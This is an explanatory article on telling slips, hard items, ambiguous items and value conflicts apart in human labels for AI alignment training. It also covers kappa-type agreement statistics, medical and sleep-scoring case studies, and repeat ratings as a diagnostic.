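# Telling ambiguity apart from difficulty in alignment training labels

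## What disagreement between raters can mean

Companies that build AI language models train and test them partly on judgments from human raters. Raters judge one item at a time, such as a prompt with two model answers or a question with a proposed solution. A preference label records which of two answers a rater thinks is better, while a correctness label records whether an answer, or a single step in it, is right. Developers often ask several raters to judge the same item independently, and the raters often disagree. An item that receives different labels is called a split.

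Raters can disagree because of carelessness, missing knowledge, a badly posed question or a real difference in values. The vote counts can look the same in every case, but each cause calls for a different response.

### How labels enter training

Preference labels usually shape a language model indirectly, through a reward model. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's requests. Next, they collect preference labels and use them to train the reward model, which learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that raters preferred. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert explains that the process relies on raters' choices because nobody can write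 down a precise formula for what people want from an answer. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference labels.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model when its answer matches a reference, passes a set of software tests or satisfies a formal proof checker. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this is now the dominant way to build reasoning models. In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer earns 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. Human correctness labels matter here whenever a person supplied the reference answer or judged the solution.

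Medical and legal advice falls in between, since an answer can be partly right. Developers score it with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a judge (often another language model) decides which criteria the answer meets. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for the reward, which divides the sum of the weights of the criteria met by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for stating the law correctly, 3 for a usable next step and −4 for citing an invented court case. An answer that does all three scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 8 = 0.5. If the judge misses the invented case, the same answer scores 1.

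### One split, told four ways

In an invented example, a tenant writes that her landlord is keeping her deposit because of scuffs on the floor, and asks what to do. Answer A says that scuffs are ordinary wear and includes a stern letter demanding the money within fourteen days, which it calls the legal deadline. Answer B explains how to look up the local rules and suggests a friendly talk with the landlord first. Of five raters, three prefer A and two prefer B.

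Perhaps the two raters who chose B misread the form, which listed the answers in reverse order, and would change their votes if they saw the item again. Their labels are slips, meaning labels that came from inattention or misread instructions and that the rater would withdraw on a second look. Having the raters look again is enough to correct them. A developer who mistakes the slips for a difference of opinion, and stores the item as 60% A and 40% B, trains the model to be unsure about an item on which all five raters would agree after a second look.

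Rater errors are common, but they seem to explain only a minority of disagreements. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) collects estimates from three projects in which people labelled grammar or worked out what pronouns refer to. Errors accounted for 15%, 25% and 30% of the disagreement, though the 30% figure covers only difficult items. Comparing two chatbot answers is a less clearly defined task than tagging nouns and verbs, so these shares are a rough guide at best.

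Suppose instead that the tenant names her city, and the law there gives landlords thirty days. The two raters who chose B know this because they used to work in housing advice. The other three think fourteen days sounds right, but would agree that B is better if they saw the statute. This is a hard item, meaning that it has an answer raters would converge on given enough skill, time or evidence. Majority vote records the wrong answer here and discards the two correct votes. Asking the three to look again won't help, since they read everything carefully the first time, and adding ten more raters without legal knowledge might only make the mistake look better established.

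*Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Raters disagreed most on conceptually demanding questions that require understanding biomedical mechanisms, and respondents' performance on those questions differed sharply by education. Unclear instructions alone would not produce that link with education.

In a third version, the tenant never says where she lives. Fourteen days is the right deadline in some places and wrong in others, and each rater has assumed a place without saying so. The item is ambiguous, meaning that it supports several labels because it lacks information or because the instructions do not settle the case. These two causes need different fixes, and *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of each. Raters who must mark "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" as a location or an organisation will split until someone adds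 a rule for cities that stand for governments. For a slur that the speaker may be reclaiming, a rule is not enough because raters need to know who is speaking.

Clearer categories can remove a lot of disagreement. Uma and colleagues describe a photo collection with eight categories, including "street", "inside city" and "tall building", which overlap in many pictures of a city. The majority label matched the official one for 77% of the images. Merging the eight categories into three raised the match to 95%. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole increase, because it is also easier to choose correctly among three broad categories than among eight narrow ones.

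Overruling or blaming someone is the wrong remedy for an ambiguous item. A tenancy lawyer asked to settle the tenant's case would also have to assume where the tenant lives, and that guess would enter the dataset with an expert's authority. Raters who are blamed can lose wages. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*, spent nine months in China documenting the hidden work people in AI training do to reconcile ambiguity with clients' demands for accuracy. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, cite that fieldwork as evidence that managers treated low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of raters and refused to pay for it.

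Finally, suppose all five raters know the law and the instructions are clear. Three think an assistant should take the side of the person it is talking to, while two think it owes some fairness to the landlord, who isn't there to give his version. This is a contested item, one on which informed raters with clear instructions still disagree because they weigh values differently. A developer can make the labels agree with a rule that the assistant always backs the user, but the raters' values will still differ. The developer will have chosen between those values, and the labels won't show that a choice was made.

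Strict rules can also make labels less meaningful. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by violence and focused on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A large enough dataset can largely cancel out scattered labelling mistakes. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) deliberately flipped correctness rewards for mathematics problems and found that flipping up to 30% at random left the direction of the training update intact. According to their theory, if each reward flips independently with probability ε, the expected update shrinks to (1 − 2ε) times its proper size but keeps its direction. At 30%, the expected update is therefore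 two fifths of its proper size. But the direction was destroyed when they flipped the same share by a rule that held across all the problems, reversing the marks of the longest correct answers and the shortest wrong ones.

Raters' slips resemble the random flips. A false belief about tenancy law that most raters share is more like the rule, as is a vague instruction that they all interpret the same way. More data of the same kind will not fix either problem, and the most widely shared errors produce no disagreement at all. Applying the result to human raters is an inference, because the test used a small model and problems with known answers, but Wilson and colleagues also expect widely held misconceptions to cause trouble.

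### Five sources, and one missing

Harvey and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement by which part of the labelling process went wrong. They built their list from 132 publications dated 1972 to 2026 and ten interviews in late 2025 with researchers in North America who had worked on labelling projects.

| Source | What went wrong | Remedies they list | Matching term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | Retrain raters, give them feedback or filter them out | Slip |
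| Ambiguity | The instructions lack information needed to fix the label | Improve the instructions, refine the labelling scheme | Ambiguous item |
| Impossibility | The data lack information needed to fix the label | Re-process or filter the data | Ambiguous item |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on implicit values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Improve the instructions, refine the labelling scheme | Contested item, if a conflict of values remains once the instructions are clear |
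| Annotator identity | The rater does not belong to the group whose judgment the developer wanted | Filter out those raters | None, since the fault lies in the choice of raters |

Nine of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed cited subjectivity as a cause of disagreement, and eight cited error, but only two each cited impossibility and identity. With so few interviewees, we can infer little from these counts about how often each cause occurs. The list is useful because it matches each cause with a way to fix it.

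The match with the four kinds of split is loose in places. "Error" includes people who game the task for pay, who have no reason to withdraw a label on a second look. "Identity" covers cases such as a language model filling in for human raters, whose labels were meant to capture human preferences, and the model's labels may look perfectly consistent. The remedies for subjectivity are more debatable because they repeat the remedies for ambiguity word for word. Kraus and Kroll warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively and want to keep the disagreement in subjective tasks, which fits contested items better. Once the instructions are clear, improving them further mostly means deciding whose values the labels should reflect.

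A bigger gap is that the list has no category for difficulty. The three raters who believed in the fourteen-day deadline had clear instructions and followed them, the prompt named the city, the deadline was a matter of fact, and they were the people the developer meant to hire, so none of the five sources fits their case. Harvey and colleagues touch on the problem elsewhere, reporting that all ten interviewees had struggled to decide whom to recruit, including whether a task needed experts. But they don't list lack of skill as a separate cause, so a team that worked only from the table could easily classify a hard item as error and retrain raters who had not been careless.

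Uma and colleagues distinguish item difficulty from ambiguity. They call an expression ambiguous when it has several clear readings and the context does not show which one the writer intended. An item is difficult when it is unclear what the right reading is at all. Their simplest example of difficulty is a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide. Raters disagree about what some of them show, but each photograph shows only one thing, such as a cat or a deer.

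### Mixed causes and moving borders

A single split can have several causes. Of the two raters who preferred answer B, one may have misread the form while the other knew the law. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic language in context, the annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them by cause. They had initially given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside the cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreements to differing interpretations that each side could recognise as valid. Some disagreements had more than one cause, such as a subjective difference and an error.

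A rater who changes her mind has not necessarily made a mistake. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of those raters may have been torn both times. Xu and Jurgens also point out that the same text can be unambiguous under one formulation of a task and ambiguous under another, so ambiguity depends on the task as well as the text.

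Whether an item counts as hard or ambiguous depends on what people know. Raters who split over a mathematical proof may suspect that the question is badly posed, until someone finds the gap in the argument and everyone agrees that the proof fails, which shows that the item was hard all along. Uma and colleagues quote a dialogue about a railway in which a speaker asks for an engine to be hooked up to a boxcar and then says to send "it" to another town. Readers can't tell whether "it" means the engine or the boxcar. Several turns later the speaker wants "it" filled with oranges, which points to the boxcar. The item is therefore ambiguous for a rater who sees only the early lines but fairly easy for one who has the whole transcript. The tiny photographs are similar. They are merely hard if the full-size originals are available, but Harvey and colleagues would call them impossible if the originals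 are gone.

Items first judged difficult can also turn out to be ambiguous. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a competition on judging how similar stories are, one team relabelled 39 sample items and found that many of those it had counted as difficult were ambiguous.

Vote counts alone cannot distinguish ambiguity from difficulty or careless slips. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three trained raters scored each conversation against a rubric, and the analysis treats every 2–1 split as "genuine ambiguity". But if three raters answer perfectly clear yes-or-no questions and each slips independently on 10% of them, 27% of the items will still split 2–1 on average (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³). The raters in that study took markedly longer on split items, which is evidence against slips as the main cause, but people slow down on hard items as well as ambiguous ones.

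Medicine is the natural place to look for better methods, because a doctor who reads a scan or a biopsy often has no independent test to check the reading against, and a wrong reading can be fatal. Uma and colleagues say that medical images particularly motivated the early methods of combining several experts' labels. Clinical researchers routinely measure how far readers agree beyond chance, using a family of statistics called kappa, and send disagreements to a panel or a senior reader for adjudication.

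## Measuring agreement with kappa, and what kappa cannot show

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. But raters can agree by luck. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will match on about half of them, so 50% agreement on a two-way choice is no evidence that either rater read the items.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for luck. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

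κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 if the raters agree on everything, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each kept their own overall share of yeses and noes but assigned them without looking at the items.

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 solutions is correct. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to 40. They split on the other 20, ten in each direction. Percent agreement is 80%. Each rater said yes half the time, so chance alone would produce two yeses on 25% of the items and two noes on another 25%. That makes Pₑ 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

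A sample of 100 items gives a fairly imprecise estimate of kappa. The standard error is 0.08, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76.

### The relatives of kappa

Cohen's version covers two raters and labels with no natural order. Statisticians have since built others for other situations.

| Measure | Formula | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Matching items ÷ all items | A first look, alongside another measure |
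| Cohen's kappa | (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ from each rater's own label shares | Two raters, unordered labels |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance), with larger penalties for larger disagreements | Two raters, ordered labels |
| Fleiss' kappa | (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₒ averaged over all pairs of raters on each item, and Pₑ the sum of the squared overall label shares | Several raters, the same number of labels on every item |
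| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ, the observed disagreement over the disagreement expected by chance | Any number of raters, missing labels, ordered or unordered labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (K − 1), where πₖ is the overall share of label k and K is the number of possible labels | Unordered labels when one label dominates, though this use is disputed |

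Cohen added weighted kappa in 1968, as Banerjee et al. recount in *Beyond kappa* (1999). It penalizes disagreements by their size, which suits scales such as "much better, slightly better, about the same", where a small disagreement matters less than a large one. The choice of penalties can change the result substantially. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, reprint the judgments of two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who sorted the records of 149 Winnipeg patients into certain, probable, possible and doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43%. Unweighted kappa is about 0.21. Weighted kappa is 0.38 if the penalty is the number of steps between the two classes, and 0.52 if it is the square of that number. Anyone who reports a weighted kappa should therefore report the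 weights too.

The full table of votes also shows a difference between the two neurologists that none of these three kappas captures. The Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" for 33 patients whom the New Orleans neurologist called "probable", and the reverse happened only 5 times. The Winnipeg neurologist evidently had a lower threshold for certainty. Landis and Koch tested for that kind of difference separately from kappa.

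Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters by counting the pairs that agree. When five raters split 3–2 over the tenant's deposit, three of the ten possible pairs agree on answer A and one agrees on answer B, so the item's agreement is 0.4. With two raters, Fleiss' kappa equals Scott's pi, which pools both raters' labels to calculate chance agreement. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Scott's pi is identical to the intraclass kappa, the version psychiatrists used in the trials described below.

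Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, single out Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as the most flexible measures for unordered labels. Alpha is often more practical in large labelling projects, where few raters see every item and some items get more labels than others. Alpha is 0 when raters disagree exactly as often as chance would produce, and systematic disagreement pushes it below 0. Published guides sometimes misdescribe this scale. For example, *Annotated tweet data of mixed Wolof-French for detecting obnoxious messages* equates an alpha of 0 with total disagreement.

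### When most items get the same label

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. Suppose the two raters judge another 100 solutions, most of them correct. Both say yes to 75, both say no to 5, and they again split on 20, ten in each direction.

| | Balanced items | Lopsided items |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 75 |
| Both say no | 40 | 5 |
| Splits | 10 + 10 | 10 + 10 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
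| Chance agreement in kappa | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| When one rater says no, how often the other does too | 80% | 33% |

Each rater now says yes to 85% of the items. By chance alone, they would both say yes to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% and both say no to 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, for a total of 74.5%. An agreement of 80% is only 5.5 percentage points above that, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.22. This is called the prevalence effect, or the kappa paradox.

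Sleep medicine has a more extreme case. *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events* compares scorers second by second on whether a sleeper's breathing was disturbed. Agreement was 94%, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.32. For mixed apnoea, a type of breathing pause, agreement rounded to 100% and kappa was 0.05.

Those kappas reflect a real problem. An agreement of 94% and a kappa of 0.32 together imply that scorers marked only about 5% of the seconds as disturbed, and that a second scorer marked only about a third of the seconds that the first had marked. Most of the 94% comes from uneventful breathing, so the low kappa is the better guide if the goal is to find disturbances.

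The American statistician Kilem Gwet takes the other side. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, he argues that kappa estimates chance agreement badly. His measure, AC1, replaces that estimate with one that cannot exceed 0.5. For yes-or-no labels it is 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of yes labels, so for the lopsided items it is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255 and AC1 is about 0.73. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-wrote, tested the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorder and described kappa's statistical problems as well documented.

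AC1 can be high even when raters agree only by chance. Suppose two raters never read the items and each clicks yes on a random 85% of them. They will agree on about 74.5% of the items. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is (0.745 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255) ≈ 0.66. AC1 is easier to justify if two raters who both say yes 85% of the time probably do so because most of the items deserve a yes. That assumption may be fair for two psychiatrists, but it is a lot to assume of people who are paid by the item and for whom yes may be the quickest click.

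A dataset dominated by one label can still have a high kappa if raters also agree on the rare cases. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three specialists review 4,283 photographs of mouths, about 91% of which showed no lesion. Fleiss' kappa was 0.92 and AC1 was 0.98. The specialists could see an AI system's verdict while they judged, which may have increased their agreement.

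For preference labels, the prevalence effect depends on how the developer records the votes. Suppose each of the 100 lopsided items compares a new model with an old one, and both raters prefer the new model on 75 items and the old one on 5. Kappa is 0.22. If the developer had shown the new model's answer first on a random half of the items and recorded the same votes as "first" or "second", the raters would still agree on 80 items, but those 80 would divide about evenly between the two labels, and kappa would rise to about 0.60. Kappa leaves out agreement that comes from both raters generally liking the new model when votes are recorded by model, but includes it when they are recorded by position. A published kappa for preference data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the developer recorded the votes.

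The simplest protection is to publish the vote table, or at least the agreement on each label separately. Readers who can see that the raters agreed on "no" only a third of the time do not need to decide whether AC1 is a sound measure.

### Words for numbers

Landis and Koch also supplied the terms people most often use to describe kappa values. They called values below zero poor, 0–0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They wanted consistent wording for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and did not base them on any study of how much disagreement does harm.

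*Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* sets out a different scale, from the statistician Joseph Fleiss, on which a kappa below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or above is excellent. A kappa of 0.28 is therefore fair on Landis and Koch's scale but poor on Fleiss's. What counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used, according to the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*. For example, more disagreement is acceptable in labels used to compare two chatbots' average performance over ten thousand prompts than in labels used to decide whether a single medical answer is safe.

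The bands make even less sense for AC1. The two raters who clicked yes at random scored 0.66, which counts as substantial on Landis and Koch's scale. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the bands this way. But *A validation study of the 30-day questionnaire*, on a Norwegian register of tonsil operations, applied one set of bands to both statistics and relied on AC1 where the two differed.

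### Depression diagnoses and sleep stages

The wording of the bands mattered a good deal for the kappa of 0.28 for major depression in the field trials of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. On the trials' own scale, 0.28 was "questionable" and 0.40 to 0.59 was good. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, had objected to such generous standards. It cited a study of children's skin lesions that described its own reliability of 0.39–0.43 as poor.

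The design of the trials explains part of the low figure. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013), 279 clinicians at eleven sites took part, and more than 86% of the 2,246 patients had two interviews with different clinicians, between four hours and two weeks apart. The second clinician did not know the first one's diagnosis. Patients may describe themselves differently on different days, so some of the disagreement could come from the patients. In the earlier DSM-IV trials, by contrast, highly trained clinicians assessed carefully selected patients, and two clinicians often rated the same videotaped interview.

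The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) uses the disorder's kappa of 0.28 to gauge how much the newer study design lowers kappa. Two raters who compare the same pair of chatbot answers are closer to clinicians watching the same videotape, since both see the same material, so a kappa above 0.28 in a labelling project does not show that its raters are more reliable than psychiatrists.

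Kappa also varied between sites. For major depression in adults, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. For bipolar I disorder, it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, although both sites used the same criteria. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the pooled kappa was 0.67.

*Part II* suggests one reason why clinicians at the Houston site agreed so much less about depression than about PTSD. Many patients there had symptoms of both. One clinician might diagnose every disorder whose criteria the patient met, while another might attribute all the symptoms to PTSD. The two would agree about PTSD and disagree about depression, even if they had noticed the same symptoms. Older editions of the manual had rules for which diagnosis took priority, and later editions removed many of them. To the extent that this caused the disagreement, the problem was ambiguous instructions,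 and more skilled clinicians would not have fixed it.

Sleep laboratories report agreement separately for each label. A scorer divides a night's recording into 30-second epochs and labels each one as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three other stages, from N1 (the lightest) to N3 (the deepest). *Interrater reliability of sleep stage scoring* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) pooled earlier studies, and *Polysomnography in Transition* (Leger, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in detail. Two newer studies used different kinds of scoring groups. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, ten scorers from seven centres scored 50 recordings. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* (Choi, Ha and colleagues, 2026), three scorers, each with at least ten years' experience, reviewed the scoring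 manual together before scoring 30 recordings.

| Stage | Lee and colleagues, pooled studies | Sleep Revolution, ten scorers | Choi and colleagues, three scorers trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Wake | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| N1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| N2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| N3 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| REM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

In the pooled column, the overall kappa of 0.76 is higher than the kappa for any single stage. The column does not describe one group of scorers, because the overall figure comes from seven studies and the stage figures come from four others. Within one study, the overall kappa is a weighted average of the kappas for the separate labels, so it cannot exceed all of them.

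N1 is the transition between wakefulness and sleep, and an overall kappa of 0.76 doesn't show how poorly scorers agree on it. Yet Choi and colleagues' three scorers reached a kappa of 0.87 on N1. Experience and training may have made them better at recognising the stage, or they may have settled on the same convention for borderline epochs. Either would raise kappa, because it measures whether raters agree, not whether they are right. Agreement also depended on the recordings. In the same study, kappa for all stages was 0.95 in patients with moderate sleep apnoea and 0.86 in those with severe apnoea, whose sleep is more broken up.

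Unanimity depends even more heavily on who takes part and how many. Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022) analysed three sets of recordings in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*. Six scorers were unanimous on 46% of epochs in one set, nine on 38% in another, and twelve on 32% in the third. The sets contained different patients, but unanimity also fell within each set as the team counted more scorers. The best-fitting curve for all three sets is 98 × n^(−0.44), where n is the number of scorers. It gives about 72% for two scorers and predicts less than 25% for twenty-four. A claim that "experts agreed unanimously on 80% of items" therefore means little unless we know how many experts there were.

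Bakker and colleagues conclude that most epochs are ambiguous. Six of the nine authors worked for Philips, whose scoring software gives a probability for each stage instead of a single answer, so the conclusion favors the company's product. Falling unanimity alone also doesn't establish that most epochs are ambiguous, because careless mistakes would reduce unanimity too.

### Three datasets with a kappa of 0.60

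Imagine three datasets of 100 yes-or-no items, each with two raters.

In dataset (a), every item has a clear answer, which is yes for half the items and no for the other half. Each rater makes random mistakes on about 11% of the items. The raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so agreement is 0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.80.

In dataset (b), 60 items are clear, 30 with the answer yes and 30 with the answer no, and every rater labels them correctly. On the other 40, each rater in effect flips a coin. Two coin flips match half the time, so two raters agree on about 60 + 20 = 80 items.

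In dataset (c), the two raters come from different camps, each with stable opinions. The camps agree on 80 items, labeling half yes and half no. They always disagree on the other 20, where the first camp says yes to ten and no to ten.

In all three datasets, the expected vote table has 40 items where both raters say yes, 40 where both say no, and ten splits in each direction. Kappa is 0.60 for each dataset. Percent agreement, AC1 and any other statistic that uses only those four counts are also identical, so a better formula cannot tell the datasets apart. But the datasets behave very differently when more raters label the items.

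| | (a) Random slips | (b) Coin flips | (c) Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa with two raters | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60, with one rater from each camp |
| Majority vote of five raters | Wrong on about 1 item | Random on 40 items | Follows the larger camp on 20 items |
| Items on which twelve raters are unanimous | About 24 | About 60 | 80, if both camps are present |

Adding raters nearly solves the problem in dataset (a). In dataset (b), it replaces 40 random labels with 40 majority labels that are just as random. In dataset (c), the result depends on which raters the developer hires. If both happen to come from the same camp, kappa is 1.00 and the disagreement disappears from the data, although it persists outside the rater pool. With six raters from each camp, Fleiss' kappa is about 0.78.

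In dataset (a), unanimity falls from 80% with two raters to 24% with twelve, although no item is ambiguous. If the sleep scorers had made independent slips that were equally likely on every epoch, 72% agreement between two scorers would become about 14% unanimity among twelve. Bakker and colleagues found 32%, so disagreement must have been concentrated on particular epochs, which makes their data look more like (b) or (c) than (a). During one long stretch of one night, six of the twelve scorers marked mostly N3, four marked mostly N2 and two marked a mixture. These solid blocks suggest that scorers differed consistently in where they drew the line between the two stages, which points towards (c).

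Even in a clear case of (b), collecting a hundred votes per item would show which 40 items split labelers about evenly, but not whether those items are hard or ambiguous.

The mix of causes behind disagreement can change during a real labeling project. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three native speakers label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to determine. Overall kappa was 0.76, calculated on the assumption that chance would spread labels evenly over the categories. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch after training to 0.60 in the seventh. The raters mostly confused negative with neutral, which the team attributes partly to indirect and ironic political comments that can be read both ways. Two of the three raters also gave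 increasingly long runs of the same label, a sign of inattention.

Kappa also varied with timing. It was 0.98 for tweets that all three raters labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the long gaps to the student raters' exams and deadlines. The software hid each rater's labels from the others but could not stop students in the same room from talking, which might also explain the 0.98. Kappa is meaningful only if the labels are independent.

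A kappa of 0.60 in a dataset's documentation therefore describes how often one group of raters agreed on one set of items, but not why they split on any particular item. To distinguish datasets (a), (b) and (c), a developer needs more data. Having the same people judge the same items again later, without seeing their first answers, would identify (c). Its raters would give the same answers every time, while raters in (a) and (b) would match their own earlier answers on only about 80% of items. More raters per item would then separate (a) from (b), because the slips in (a) are scattered over all 100 items and the coin flips in (b) stay on the same 40.

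## Collecting labels that reveal why raters split

Labelling teams usually store one label per rater for each item, and the label looks the same whether the rater was careless, torn, uninformed or certain. Only the raters can explain which it was, and a team can seldom reach them after the project ends, so it has to decide beforehand what else to ask.

### Asking the same rater twice

Repeat ratings, in which the same raters judge items again without seeing their first answers, would distinguish (c) from the other two of the three imaginary datasets with a kappa of 0.60. If several raters repeat the same items, the ratings can also distinguish (a) from (b), because the changed answers are concentrated on particular items only in (b). The table shows the expected results if five raters label all 100 items twice.

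| | (a) Random slips | (b) Coin flips | (c) Two camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers each rater changes | About 20 | About 20 | 0 |
| Items on which none of the five raters changes | About 33 | About 61 | 100 |
| Items on which at least three of the five change | About 6 | About 20 | 0 |

The last two rows depend on all five raters repeating the same items. If each rater repeats a different random sample, the team learns how often raters change their minds but not whether they do so on the same items.

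Repeat ratings also provide a baseline for disagreement between people. If two raters say yes to a yes-or-no item with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on any one occasion, they disagree with each other with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Each disagrees with her own earlier answer with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) over the two raters. Subtracting this average from the probability that they disagree with each other leaves (p₁ − p₂)², which is zero for every item in (a) and (b) and 1 for the 20 disputed items in (c). So if two raters disagree with each other no more often than with themselves, there is no sign of a lasting difference between them, however low their kappa.

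Jackson and colleagues asked pathologists to diagnose breast biopsies again, months after their first diagnosis. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ, in which the cancer cells are still confined to a milk duct. The figure was 53% for benign samples with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer.

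General carelessness would have lowered all three figures by similar amounts, so this looks much more like dataset (b) than (a). It also means that when one pathologist calls a slide atypia and another doesn't, they may have different standards, but the first might well have labeled it differently on a second reading.

The 53% figure could have either of two explanations, since raters will waver in both cases. The atypia slides may have a right answer that takes more skill or more tissue to find, or the criteria may not define exactly where atypia begins.

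Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out a statistical model that makes the same limitation easy to see. They treat the label that rater i gives item j on occasion t as a true value plus three kinds of error:

label = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the true value, βⱼ is error that comes from the item, ρᵢ is the rater's stable tendency and σᵢⱼₜ is variation between occasions, such as from tiredness. In one of their illustrations, a person twice marks as true the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, while another person with less medical knowledge twice marks it false. In a second illustration, two people agree that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is, but on the next occasion one of them gets it wrong. The two cases can look identical in a single round of labels, but repeating the labels distinguishes them by separating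 ρ from σ.

But β covers both difficulty and ambiguity, and ρ covers both ignorance and conviction. Chew and colleagues list missing expertise, low conscientiousness and ideological leanings together as sources of stable error. In the tenant example, raters who wrongly believed in a fourteen-day deadline would still believe in it six months later, and raters who thought the assistant owed the landlord some fairness would still think so. Perfect self-agreement rules out wavering, but it doesn't show whether a rater's answer comes from a mistake or a value.

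A rater can also consistently answer a different question from the one intended. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each would pass a repeat test. Their preferences are real but concern different qualities, so the solution is to define "helpful" more clearly.

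Developers rarely have the data to run even the basic test. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person seldom rates the same output twice in the more widely used preference datasets, which limited the datasets they could use.

Repeat labels add little to the cost of a dataset. Each one costs as much as a first label, but a team doesn't need many. With 10,000 items and three labels each, having the same three people repeat the same 200 items adds 600 labels to 30,000, or 2%. If a rater's self-agreement is about 80%, 200 repeats are enough to estimate it to within about 5 or 6 percentage points. It is harder to keep the raters around long enough for them to forget their first answers. If they remember and copy those answers on half the items, measured self-agreement in dataset (b) rises from 80% to 90%, and many random answers start to look like firm opinions.

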